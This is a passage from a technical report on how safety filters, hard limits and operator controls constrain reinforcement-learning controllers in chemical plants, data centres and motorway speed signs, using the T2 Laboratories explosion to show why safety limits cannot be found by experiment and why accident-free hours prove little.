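Once the function exists, using it takes little computation. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, show how to build the function directly from an invariant set when the process is linear and its limits form a convex shape. The margin depends on how far the set would have to shrink before the current state lay on its edge. They ran the filter on an electric motor drive that needs a new command every 150 microseconds, and the slowest calculation took about 28 microseconds.

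### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids calculating a large safe set in advance. At every step it checks that an escape route exists. Schoellig and colleagues write the problem in a form close to this:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_learner‖² over the actions u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1),

subject to

- x₀ = the present state
- x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i) for every step of the plan
- g(x_i, u_i) ≤ 0 for every step of the plan
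- x_N is in S_f.

Here N is the number of steps in the plan, g ≤ 0 expresses the limits, and S_f is a small set of states in which a simple controller is known to keep the system safe. The filter searches for plans that start from the current state, follow the model, stay within every limit and end in S_f. It picks the plan whose first action is closest to the learner's, applies only that action, and then plans again, as in model predictive control.

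On a reactor, S_f might be a narrow range around the normal temperature with the feed closed. If the learner's next action would increase the feed, the filter checks whether the reactor could run that way for one step and still return to S_f. If it could, the filter allows the action. If the solver finds no plan at some later step, the filter can follow the rest of its previous plan, which ends in S_f.

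This method does most of its computing while the plant is running instead of at the design stage. For a linear process with simple limits, each step is a standard problem that software solves quickly, but a nonlinear reactor makes the problem much harder. A variant that needs less computing fixes the backup response in advance, such as full cooling and no feed, and only simulates whether that response would still work after the learner's action.

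| Method | What it must know | Work in advance | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | A range that is safe in every state | Almost none | Almost none |
| Action mask | Which actions are safe now | Writing the rules | A check on each action |
| Shield | A finite model that covers all behaviour | Grows exponentially with the number of states | A check against stored results |
| Reachability analysis | A model and its worst disturbances | Grows exponentially with the number of variables | A check against stored results |
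| Barrier function | A model and a valid margin function | Finding the function | One small optimisation |
| Predictive filter | A model and a small safe set | Little | Planning several steps ahead |

### Learning inside a reactor's invariant set

In *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023) used a simulated reactor to test what an invariant set adds to a learner. The reaction gives off heat, and the learner controls only the coolant temperature, between about 12 and 42°C. The reactor must stay between about 72 and 82°C.

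The researchers first calculated the largest invariant set, which covers the full permitted temperature range but only part of the concentration range. If the reactor holds too much or too little unreacted ingredient, no coolant temperature can keep it within its limits, even if its current temperature is normal.

They then used the set in training. Every episode started inside it. The learner earned 10,000 points for each step that stayed inside and lost 1,000 for leaving, after which it went back to its previous state to try again. They trained 20 learners this way for 10,000 episodes each. In tests without a filter, the learners left the set in 8.42 percent of episodes on average. Learners trained with only the ordinary temperature and concentration limits failed in 34.30 percent. After five times as much training, these learners still failed in 14.58 percent.

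Knowing the set made learning much more efficient but did not make the learners safe. Results from runs of the same method ranged from 0.02 to 13.90 percent, so a company that trained only one learner and happened to get the best result might badly misjudge the method.

The researchers next put a supervisor between one of these learners and the reactor to predict the state that would follow each action. If that state is outside the set, the learner immediately trains further. If it still finds no safe action, the supervisor takes one from a backup table. With the supervisor in place, the reactor stayed inside the set in all 10,000 test episodes. The extra training also cut the learner's failure rate without the supervisor from 7.91 to 0.02 percent.

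In a further test, the temperature and concentration of the incoming liquid varied unpredictably within known bounds. The invariant set became smaller, because some states were no longer safe under the worst variation. The supervisor now searched for the worst disturbance before it approved an action. The search took 0.2 seconds on average, and the reactor needed a new command only every six seconds. There were again no failures in 10,000 episodes. When the researchers used the smaller set without the search, the reactor left it in 28 episodes.

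Safety reduced performance somewhat. For the goal the researchers chose, the best steady temperature was only 0.02°C below the upper limit. Learners trained for this goal settled far from that temperature, apparently because the penalty for leaving the set discouraged them from operating near its edge.

The simulated reactor followed the same equations as the supervisor's model, apart from disturbances that the supervisor could bound. The perfect record therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. A real reactor would be a harder test, because deposits form on its cooling surfaces and its reaction rate is not known exactly.

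### When the assumptions fail

Except for the simplest rules, such as a clip or a timed mask, these methods need a model that covers everything the process might do. According to Krasowski and colleagues, methods that guarantee safety cannot be used without such a model. The model can be imprecise, but it must include the worst case. If the inflow to the water tank could reach 3 litres a second, which is more than the model includes, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The shield would still allow the action, because its guarantee covers only the flows in the model.

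Designing the filter for the worst case leaves the learner fewer allowed actions. In the barrier example, suppose engineers know only that the reaction adds between 1 and 3°C in a step. The filter must use 3°C, so it requires 1°C of cooling instead of allowing 1°C of heating. Better data on the reaction would let the plant run hotter with the same guarantee.

Engineers do not always know the worst case. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how far a small drone strayed from its model's predictions. The largest error was 0.0205 in simulation and 0.1267 on the real drone. Because many of the real measurements were outliers, they set the filter's bound at 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations. That is reasonable for a toy-sized drone, but some real errors exceeded that bound, and the mathematical guarantee does not cover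 them.

A filter also depends on its sensors. If the thermometer reads 3°C low, a filter that holds the reading below 180°C may let the reactor reach 183°C. Engineers can allow for a known error like this by lowering the filter's limit to 177°C. At a reading of 170°C, the margin is then 7°C, the permitted rise is 1.4°C, and the filter allows 0.4°C of heating. The lower limit does not help if the thermometer fails completely or drifts further than expected. The filter usually shares its sensors with the learner, so it cannot replace the separate trip.

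If an unexpected disturbance pushes the process out of its safe set, the filter may find no permitted action and need a fallback rule. Some designs then relax the limits and choose the action that breaches them least. Wabersich and colleagues prove that their filter returns a linear process to the safe set if the process is still inside a larger set from which recovery is possible. A reactor past its point of no return is outside any such set, so only the trip or the relief valve can help.

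### Filtering in training or only in use

Engineers can train a learner freely in a simulator and add the filter afterwards, so one filter works with any finished learner. But because the learner's actions were never corrected during training, it may keep proposing ones that the filter blocks. The equipment then jerks back and forth as the learner pushes the process toward the limit and the filter pulls it back, a problem engineers call chattering.

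Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared both approaches on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5 percent smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break the limits. One learner trained with no filter, another with a penalty for each breach, and a third with a predictive filter. The filtered learner also started each flight from a state the filter had approved and lost points whenever the filter corrected it. The highest possible score was 250.

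| | No filter in training | Penalty in training | Filter in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the filter in use | 200.2 | 210.3 | 214.1 |
| Score with the filter removed | 222.1 | 222.2 | 31.2 |
| Training steps that broke a limit | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.22% |
| Computing time per training step | 2.3 ms | 2.8 ms | 11.6 ms |

The filter most clearly improved safety during training. The remaining breaches happened because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter would always find an answer. Each step took about five times as long to compute, but the learner needed fewer steps. Its commands were less than half as jerky as those of the learner trained without a filter. The difference in final score is less certain, because the lead over the penalty version was only four points and scores varied by about 14 points or more.

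Removing the filter cut the filtered learner's score from 214.1 to 31.2, because the learner had come to depend on the filter's corrections. A heavier penalty for needing corrections prevented this drop, but every learner still broke the limits without its filter. A plant that trains a learner with a filter therefore has to keep the filter running as part of the controller.

Oh and colleagues prove that filtering during training need not reduce the performance a learner can finally reach, as many researchers have assumed it must. Their theorem covers a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action would take the process out of the largest invariant set. Such a filter leaves every safe action available, so the best policy a learner can find with it is as good as the best safe policy overall. They also assume that training starts inside the set and that the process does not change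 over time. If an over-cautious filter forbids the best actions, the result no longer applies.

The same team tested the idea on a simulated car with more than 40 measurements, too many for an exact reachability calculation. One filter, which used a neural network to estimate which states were safe, reduced breaches but did not eliminate them. (*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, by Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), describes a learned filter that comes with a mathematical certificate.) The other filter simulated whether the car could still stop after each action, and it allowed no breaches. Learners trained with either filter ended up performing at least as well as those trained without one. The stopping test works because a stationary car is safe. A hot reactor full of unreacted feed has no equivalent safe state, so its filter has to rely on a model of the reaction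 and the cooling.

How the filter corrects an action also affects performance. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments with a pendulum and a simulated drone, replacing unsafe actions with safe ones gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms, ahead of masks and of filters that pick the nearest safe action. At the Lemgo junction, the mask did better than a layer that replaced illegal requests. The junction controller has eight choices, and long waits follow a poor one, whereas the pendulum and the drone need continuous small corrections, so neither result is a reliable guide to the other kind of process.

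## What limits govern the learning controllers already at work?

Learning controllers already run a distillation column in Japan, part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia, the cooling of large buildings, and speed-limit signs on a motorway in Tennessee. Where operators have published details, people set the limits in advance, and conventional software or equipment enforces them. The cases differ mainly in how much the learner controls directly and whether it may experiment on the live system.

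### A butadiene column in Japan

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber at Yokkaichi in Japan. One ingredient is butadiene, a flammable gas that the plant separates from other hydrocarbons by distillation. The substances boil at similar temperatures, so the distillation column works well only if its liquid level stays steady. Waste heat from other processes supplies part of the heating, and steam supplies the rest. The waste heat varies, and a sudden shower can cool the column.

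PID and model predictive control ran much of the plant but could not manage this column well. Operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, trying to hold the level while using as much waste heat as possible. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura explains that the company did not want to replace control methods that already worked, so it looked for a process that still needed frequent attention. The choice also had a safety advantage, because the operators could go back to adjusting the valves by hand if the learner failed.

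The project began in August 2020, when the plant belonged to the chemical company JSR. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, supplied a reinforcement learning method that it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The learner trained by trial and error on a simulator of the plant. *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Chemical Processing by a Yokogawa vice president, reports that it needed only about 30 trials.

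The team then tested the trained model on records of past operation, checking whether it was stable and what it did when the plant had run into problems (Yokogawa, 2022). They also gave it live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour, or could not see a clear energy saving, they went back to training.

The Japanese government's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries, March 2021) describes a learning controller that, for six months, only recommended settings. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the settings they accepted into the control system. Even during this period, the controller could recommend only values within the equipment's allowable safety specifications.

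Direct control began on 17 January 2022 and ran until 21 February, a total of 840 hours. At their previous rate, operators would have adjusted the valves about 3,360 times in that period. Nobody took over manually, and all the product met its specification. The companies had set a target of at least 30 days, to finish before a scheduled shutdown.

The operators were less relaxed than these results suggest. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could stop it and return to ordinary control. But an off switch is less useful if operators feel they must ask before using it, because the process can change considerably during the call.

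The learner resumed control after the shutdown, and the company formally adopted it in March 2023. It has been in routine use for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it maintained the level with 40 percent less steam than manual control, and that it stayed stable while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C over the year. All these figures come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article.

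The companies' accounts seem to conflict on whether the model changed. The 2023 release says that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown, but Yokogawa's case study describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. If the model did change, the 35-day test is direct evidence only about the earlier version.

### The limits around the column

The learner runs on a separate computer that sends its commands to the plant's ordinary control system over a standard data link, an arrangement that Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), in *Smart control, real impact*, describe. Several of the layers in the reactor example therefore have counterparts here:

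- Rule-based limits restrict what the learner can do.
- The control system's existing alarms still warn the operators.
- Existing interlocks still block an action, or shut equipment down, unless set conditions hold.
- Separate emergency shutdown equipment works alongside the control system.
- Operators can switch the learner off.

"The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura told Control Global.

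The learning controller is also meant to keep the liquid level within 5 percent of its target, and the staff would like to narrow this to 2 percent. This band is an operating limit, so narrowing it would not change the interlock settings. The companies' accounts do not include those settings or the values of the rule-based limits.

Yokogawa also checked the model against a Japanese government guideline on AI reliability, one of its vice presidents says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*. The guideline is probably the Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021). It was not fully independent of the project, because the Yokogawa manager who proposed the test and the JSR manager who agreed to it had met on the committee that drew up a guideline of this kind.

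The plant's staff would like to use the method next in the downstream polymerisation process, and expect this to be difficult. Polymerisation gives off heat, so the limits would have to cover runaway reactions and a build-up of unreacted feed, as in the polymer reactor described earlier. Four good years on a distillation column are weak evidence that the rule-based limits for such a reactor would be right.

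### Other plants

Yokogawa has since used the same method at a larger site, Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, October 2025) reports that several learning agents now jointly control the removal of acid gases there. A liquid called an amine absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the natural gas, and steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the liquid.

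The introduction followed the pattern set at Yokkaichi. Yokogawa built a simulator, trained and evaluated the learners on it, and then connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. The learners took over control section by section, in three phases. According to early company figures, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 percent and power use by about 5 percent, and operators intervened manually far less. This saves work, but it also gives operators less practice at running the unit by hand, which they must do if they switch the learners off.

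At Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical business, operators decide whether to use the settings that an AI system recommends. The system, COMPAS, helps run plants at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium that separate 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from similar hydrocarbons. Engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions with a physical model that they had checked against plant data, then trained a faster AI model on the results. The AI model recommends efficient settings on a screen within seconds. Evonik reported in November 2026 that steam use per unit of product had fallen by about 6 percent.

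COMPAS saves energy partly by reducing the margin that operators traditionally left when running such columns so that the product would always meet its specification. If the software reduces the margin slightly too much, the likely result is impure product. Reducing the margin below a reactor's temperature limit in the same way would use up the time that a trip needs to work.

In a live proof of concept at the plastics producer Borouge's site in Abu Dhabi, Honeywell's platform is meant to detect abnormal situations early and act on the operator's behalf to resolve them, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). Borouge was still assessing whether to extend it. If the software that runs the process also handles its alarms, an analyst may no longer be able to count the operator's response to alarms as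 a separate layer of protection.

The Japanese government's record includes a design by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks for a system that would send settings straight to a plant, within a safe range. The system would also report when conditions had moved outside those in its training data, because limits on its output would not alert operators to this. The developers recognised that these reports could be wrong, and aimed to limit how often the system classified unfamiliar conditions as familiar.

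### Cooling data centres and buildings

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data centre staff. Carrying these out took too much effort, so by late 2017 the companies had let the software control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the system worked, including how its commands were checked.

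Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded any action it had low confidence in and checked the rest against a list of safety constraints written by the data-centre operators. Of those that passed, it chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It sent that action from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own list of constraints.

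The second check guarded against faults in the cloud software and errors in transmission, but it could not catch a danger missing from both lists. If the learner broke a constraint, the system moved automatically to a neutral state, smoothly enough that the equipment did not lurch. Operators could switch from AI control to the site's ordinary rules at any time.

Google also confined the learner to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, accepting smaller savings as a result. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 to about 30 percent as the system gathered data. The company planned to widen the range as the technology matured, but only people could make that change.

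*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been a form of predictive control. A later DeepMind paper calls its method reinforcement learning and says the core algorithm is similar to the one used in Google's data centres, so the survey seems slightly too cautious. In either case, the controller learned its predictions from data and operated within fixed limits.

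That later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), is unusually open about what went wrong. The researchers worked with Trane, a building-equipment company, to run the cooling plants of a university and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, and the learner and Trane's conventional controller ran on alternate days. The learner used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

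The team had no accurate simulator, so the learner had to explore on the real equipment. Old records were little help because the conventional controller had repeatedly made the same choices, and networks trained on those records often made predictions that did not depend on the action chosen.

The researchers divided the limits into two kinds. There were 59 constraints on actions, such as the range of a setting, and the software never considered an action that broke one. Another 24 applied to later sensor readings. Nobody could guarantee those, because they depended on how the building responded, so the learner had to predict them. It allowed an action only if

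m + αs ≤ limit,

where m is the average prediction of several neural networks, s is how much the networks disagree, and α sets how heavily the disagreement counts. Suppose chilled water must stay at or below 45°F and α is 1. (These figures are invented.)

| Action | Average prediction | Disagreement | Value checked | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2°F | 0.5°F | 44.7°F | Yes |
| B | 43.9°F | 1.5°F | 45.4°F | No |

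Action B has a lower predicted temperature, but the software rejects it because the networks' prediction is less certain. Among the actions that passed this check, the learner usually took the one with the lowest predicted energy use, counting uncertainty as a disadvantage. Occasionally it explored by counting uncertainty as an advantage, but it still chose only from the actions that had passed.

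The check was only as accurate as the predictions it used, and the learner sometimes broke the constraints that depended on them. It met those constraints most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Some constraints were so tight that both controllers broke them, and some combinations of constraints left no permitted action. The building managers had never had to write down their limits so precisely before, and Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to correct the list of limits during the trials.

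The managers had agreed to tolerate a small amount of violation, so occasional breaches were acceptable in this trial. Letting a building get too warm for a while is a nuisance, and the building's own management system still checked each command and could change it. Neither the exploration nor the mid-trial corrections would be acceptable where a limit keeps a vessel from bursting.

DeepMind's software was still adjusting the cooling in Google's data centres in July 2022, according to The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022), and Google had begun to offer a similar service to its cloud customers. By then, former DeepMind staff had founded Phaidra to sell such controls to industry. Jim Gao, one of the two people who described Google's system in 2018, now runs the company. In 2026, Phaidra announced work with several data-centre companies. It describes its arrangement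 with one of them, Aligned Data Centers, as giving insights to the operating staff.

The reported savings call for caution. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised Google's original figure of 40 percent because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it. It also cites savings of 14 to 21 percent in a working data centre, from a learning controller trained on past records. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may not predict savings at other sites.

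*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews a result that favours enforced limits over penalties. One learner first imitated an existing controller, and software then corrected its actions. It overheated equipment far less often than a learner that relied on penalties in its reward. The review also cites a field study in which a learned controller got worse as conditions changed.

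### Speed limits on a motorway

On 8 March 2024, a learned policy began setting the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, in both directions. Overhead signs lower the limit in steps as drivers approach a traffic jam, to prevent collisions at the back of the queue. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, trained the policy in a simulator with eight signs and tested it there with 34. They then fed it live sensor data without letting it control anything, and later connected it to all 67 signs. Every 30 seconds, the policy picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each sign.

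The reward included a term for safety, but the researchers found that the learner could still break the rules, so they put four hard limits around it:

| Rule | Source | How the software enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits fall by no more than 10 mph from one sign to the next | The national traffic manual, the MUTCD | An action mask removes higher speeds |
| Posted limits stay close to the real traffic speed | Transport authority | Software replaces some choices of 30 or 70 mph |
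| No sign exceeds the maximum for its stretch of road | Road design and safety | Software lowers the number |
| No single sign shows a higher limit than both its neighbours | Local design requirement | Software lowers it to match the lower neighbour |

If the next sign down the road shows 40 mph, the mask removes 60 and 70 from the learner's choices. If traffic is moving at 43 mph and the learner picks 30, the second rule rounds the traffic speed up and posts 50 instead. Officials wanted limits they could explain to drivers, even though this rules out some of the more unusual ways of breaking up traffic jams.

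By the end of April 2024, the system had made about 10 million decisions and affected 8 million trips. The safety guards left the policy's choice unchanged up to 98 percent of the time. Even at 98 percent, they would have changed about 200,000 of the 10 million decisions. Some of those corrections may have concerned only appearance or consistency, but the guards were in regular use.

A bad speed limit is less dangerous than a bad green light, because drivers can see the traffic ahead and many ignore the signs anyway. Zhang and colleagues assumed in training that only 5 percent of drivers would comply.

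### Street signals and air traffic

Much of the research on learned traffic signal control remains in simulation. The learning controller in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* outperformed fixed-time and actuated controllers under real traffic patterns, but only in a simulation of one junction. Kwesiga and colleagues point out that many studies simplify the signal timings, which makes it harder to judge how a learning controller would behave with a real signal controller.

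Some systems have been used on real streets. Google's Green Light uses driving data to suggest new signal timings, which a city's engineers review and enter themselves. The British company VivaCity has gone further and tested reinforcement learning at live junctions in Greater Manchester. British roadside controllers time the minimum greens and the intervals between conflicting greens, so a learner can request the next phase but cannot change those times.

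Air traffic researchers have moved more gradually. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (Britain's main air traffic control company), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, tests AI agents in a digital copy of British airspace and set out to progress to shadow trials. In a shadow trial, an agent receives live traffic data and decides what it would tell each pilot, but human controllers continue to direct the aircraft. If the agent's instructions would have brought two aircraft closer than the separation minimum, researchers can record the error without endangering anyone.

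### What the operators have published

A learning controller with a clean record may have stayed well inside its limits, or the limits may have caught its mistakes. Distinguishing the two requires a count of how often software changed the learner's commands and how often an alarm, interlock or trip acted. The Nashville team published a figure for its guards, and Luo and colleagues published how often their learner met each predicted constraint. For the ENEOS column, the companies report no manual takeover in 840 hours and no model-related problems in four years, but they give no such count, and companies seldom do. These cases therefore cannot show how often the protective layers were needed, and hours without trouble are weak evidence about rare accidents.

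| System | What is learned | Who set the limits | Where they are enforced | Did the learner explore on the live system? | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS column | Two valve settings | Engineers, from the equipment's safety specifications | Rules around the learner; alarms and interlocks | No, it trained on a simulator | Operators |
| Fadhili gas plant | Control of acid gas removal | Unclear | Existing plant safety functions | It trained on a simulator | Unclear |
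| Evonik Oxeno | Recommended settings | Operators decide each time | No direct control | No, it trained on simulated data | Operators can ignore it |
| Google data centres | Effects of cooling settings | Data-centre operators | Cloud software, then the local control system | It learned from live data; deliberate exploration is unclear | Operators |
| Two buildings with Trane | Effects of cooling settings | Building managers, with Trane and DeepMind | The learner's own checks, then the building management system | Yes, among actions that passed the checks | The building system can return to its own rules |
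| Interstate 24 signs | Posted speed limits | National manual and transport authorities | Action mask and safety guards | No, it trained on a simulator | Unclear |

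## Why can the limit not be found by experiment on the plant?

A learning controller finds a good feed rate by trying several and keeping the one that works best. Finding a safety limit this way would mean raising the temperature a little at a time until something went wrong, then staying below that point. HSE's *Chemical reactor safety* advises inspectors that it is "clearly not safe" to test unknown reactions by heating them in a full-size vessel, because a vigorous reaction may overwhelm the vessel's protection.

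Several reasons support that advice, and some apply much more to reactors than to other processes. A company in Florida nearly ran the experiment unintentionally, without any learning software.

### T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories was a small firm in Jacksonville that made a petrol additive called MCMT. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), one of the firm's two owners, a chemist, worked out the process from old patents, which described the chemistry but not its dangers. In 2000 and 2001 the chemist made about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor. None went above 380°F (193°C) or showed extreme heating.

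In the first step of the process, molten sodium reacts with one of the ingredients and gives off heat and hydrogen. Above 390°F (199°C) the sodium also reacts with the solvent, far more violently. The laboratory batches had all stayed at least ten degrees below that temperature, and the owners probably never knew about the second reaction.

T2 began production in a 2,450-gallon reactor in January 2004. Three of the first ten batches heated up unexpectedly:

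| Batch | What happened | What T2 did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unexpected heating in the first step | Changed the recipe and added cooling to that step |
| 5 | The reaction ran away | Changed the recipe again |
| 10 | Unexpected heating, less severe than in batch 5 | Made batch 11, then told investors that the start-up had succeeded |
| 42 | No reported upset | Had raised the batch size by a third, with no recorded safety analysis |

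By December 2007 the plant was making three batches a week. On 19 December, during batch 175, the operator reported a cooling problem at 1:23 pm. The vessel burst ten minutes later and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people and injured 32.

T2 had experienced overheating, which was a warning of the right hazard. But it changed the recipe for each of the first ten batches, so nobody could tell whether a change had fixed the overheating or the problem had not come back yet. A learning controller that adjusts several settings after each bad result and keeps the first combination that gives good product could make the same mistake.

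The extra cooling also made the process depend on a water supply with no backup. A design consultant had told T2 that it needed a HAZOP, which would probably have led to proper tests of the reaction, but the CSB found no evidence that T2 ever did one.

### The failure cannot be undone

Trial and error works only if it is possible to try again after an error. The explosion killed one of T2's owners and the operator and destroyed the plant, and T2 never made another batch. Other people did learn from the accident. For example, few chemical engineering degrees covered reactive hazards, and the CSB recommended that they do so.

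This objection depends on what happens when the process crosses the limit. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) accept that people normally solve complicated problems by trial and error. But they argue that the method works badly when an error can harm very many people, or when the damage is permanent or takes years to show. Evidence of harm from the pesticide DDT, for example, took about 25 years to build up.

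A building that gets too warm for an afternoon has none of these features, so the building managers in the Trane trials could let a learning controller break some of the temperature limits.

Engineers may also learn less from a destructive experiment than the damage would suggest. The CSB concluded that T2's cooling had failed, but it could not tell how. It listed six possibilities, including a stuck valve, a blocked pipe, a false temperature reading and mineral scale in the cooling jacket. Morone and Woodhouse argue similarly that a nuclear meltdown can follow many courses, so even several deliberate full-scale meltdowns would probably leave the main questions open. Laboratory tests after the T2 accident identified the second reaction, and the damage was limited to some burst test cells.

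### Safe batches reveal little about hotter ones

T2's chemist could have made 1,100 test batches instead of 110 without learning anything more about the second reaction, as long as every batch stayed below 380°F. More data at safe temperatures makes a model more accurate at those temperatures, but it doesn't reveal a reaction that has not yet noticeably started.

The change in size added another unknown. The production reactor held about 9,300 litres. A vessel of the same shape with 9,300 times the volume is about 21 times as wide, so it has about one twenty-first as much surface per litre to lose heat through. The laboratory reactor sometimes needed heating and never needed cooling, but the production reactor overheated in its first batch. Most of the risks of scaling up a process come from changes in heat loss, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Safety by Design*.

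Ordinary operation sometimes gives useful information about rare events. Researchers estimated the risk of 1,000-foot aircraft separation from small height errors, and the Phoenix study counted drivers running red lights because crashes were too rare to count. Both methods assume that the rare event is a larger or unluckier version of the common one. That assumption would have been wrong at T2, because a batch at 400°F involves a reaction that does not occur at 370°F.

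The assumption can also mislead people who study automated cars. Developers commonly report how often a human driver has to take over, and this figure tends to fall as the software improves. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider the trend useful for planning tests but not for supporting safety claims.

### What accident-free hours can prove

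Even if nothing about the process changes, a clean record supports only a modest claim. Suppose accidents happen at random at a constant rate of λ an hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is

e^(−λt).

If λ is 3/t, the chance of a clean run of t hours is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. The chance is even lower if the true rate is above 3/t, so statisticians call 3/t the 95 percent upper bound. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/t. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give tables based on the same rule in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*.

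| Record without an accident | Highest rate it leaves open, at 95 percent |
|---|---|
| 840 hours, as in the ENEOS trial | 0.0036 an hour, or one in 280 hours |
| Four years, about the length of that learner's routine use | 0.75 a year, or one in 16 months |
| T2's first 174 batches | 0.017 a batch, or one in 58 batches |
| About 3,400 years | One in ten million hours |

The 840 hours alone could not rule out an accident every 12 days on the ENEOS column. Nobody thinks the rate is that high, and engineers have other reasons to trust the column, such as its alarms and interlocks. At three batches a week, T2's record before the explosion was compatible with almost three explosions a year.

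Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put this more simply in a 1993 article. If nothing is known about the failure rate beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has roughly even odds of running for another t hours without one. Judged on its record alone, a system that has run for four years without a failure therefore has roughly even odds of lasting another four.

In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). Observing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

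They also tested the counterargument that software improves as people find and fix its faults, so its future reliability can be predicted from the trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target. The later faults appear so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

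All these figures assume a constant failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the software must receive exactly the same mix of inputs in future as it did during the recorded operation, and that someone must have noticed every failure. They describe a program whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly, a problem that no amount of operation without interference would have revealed.

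Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to the whole approach. They point out that software does not wear out, but fails whenever the conditions for a particular fault occur. Their example is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails the next day. One failure in four years is within the 3/t bound, so the average is not wrong. But every copy of the program fails on the same day, so a company that has installed it at 50 plants would have 50 failures at once.

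Aviation's main software standard does not accept failure rates of this kind as evidence, while IEC 61508 accepts them under certain conditions. Even if the statisticians are right, proving safety by running the plant takes too long for any demanding target, and the operating hours prove even less if their critics are right.

### Does retraining restart the count?

A controller that keeps learning does not stay the same for a month, let alone 3,400 years. Daniels and Tudor take the strict view that any change to the software restarts the count, unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. A controller retrained every week would then never accumulate more than 168 hours of data, too little to rule out an accident rate of one in 56 hours. At T2, only the 133 batches made at the larger size before the explosion would count, and the upper bound on the accident rate would rise from one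 in 58 batches to one in 44.

After a small change, it seems reasonable to keep some of the earlier evidence but not all of it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much to keep in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. In their example, an automated car has driven safely through a winter and now has to drive in summer. If the assessors are 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure count as about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessors' confidence that the two seasons are comparable limits the result.

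The car's software does not change in that example, and the researchers leave software changes to future work. Retraining is probably a harder case. An engineer would need a reason to believe the new version is no worse than the old, but a learner rewarded for output may have increased its output by moving closer to a limit.

Repeated retraining also adds up. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that improve over successive generations, warns that a safety bound for one round does not establish a lifetime guarantee. Suppose each weekly version has a 1 percent chance of containing a dangerous fault, independently of the others. The chance that at least one version in a year contains one is

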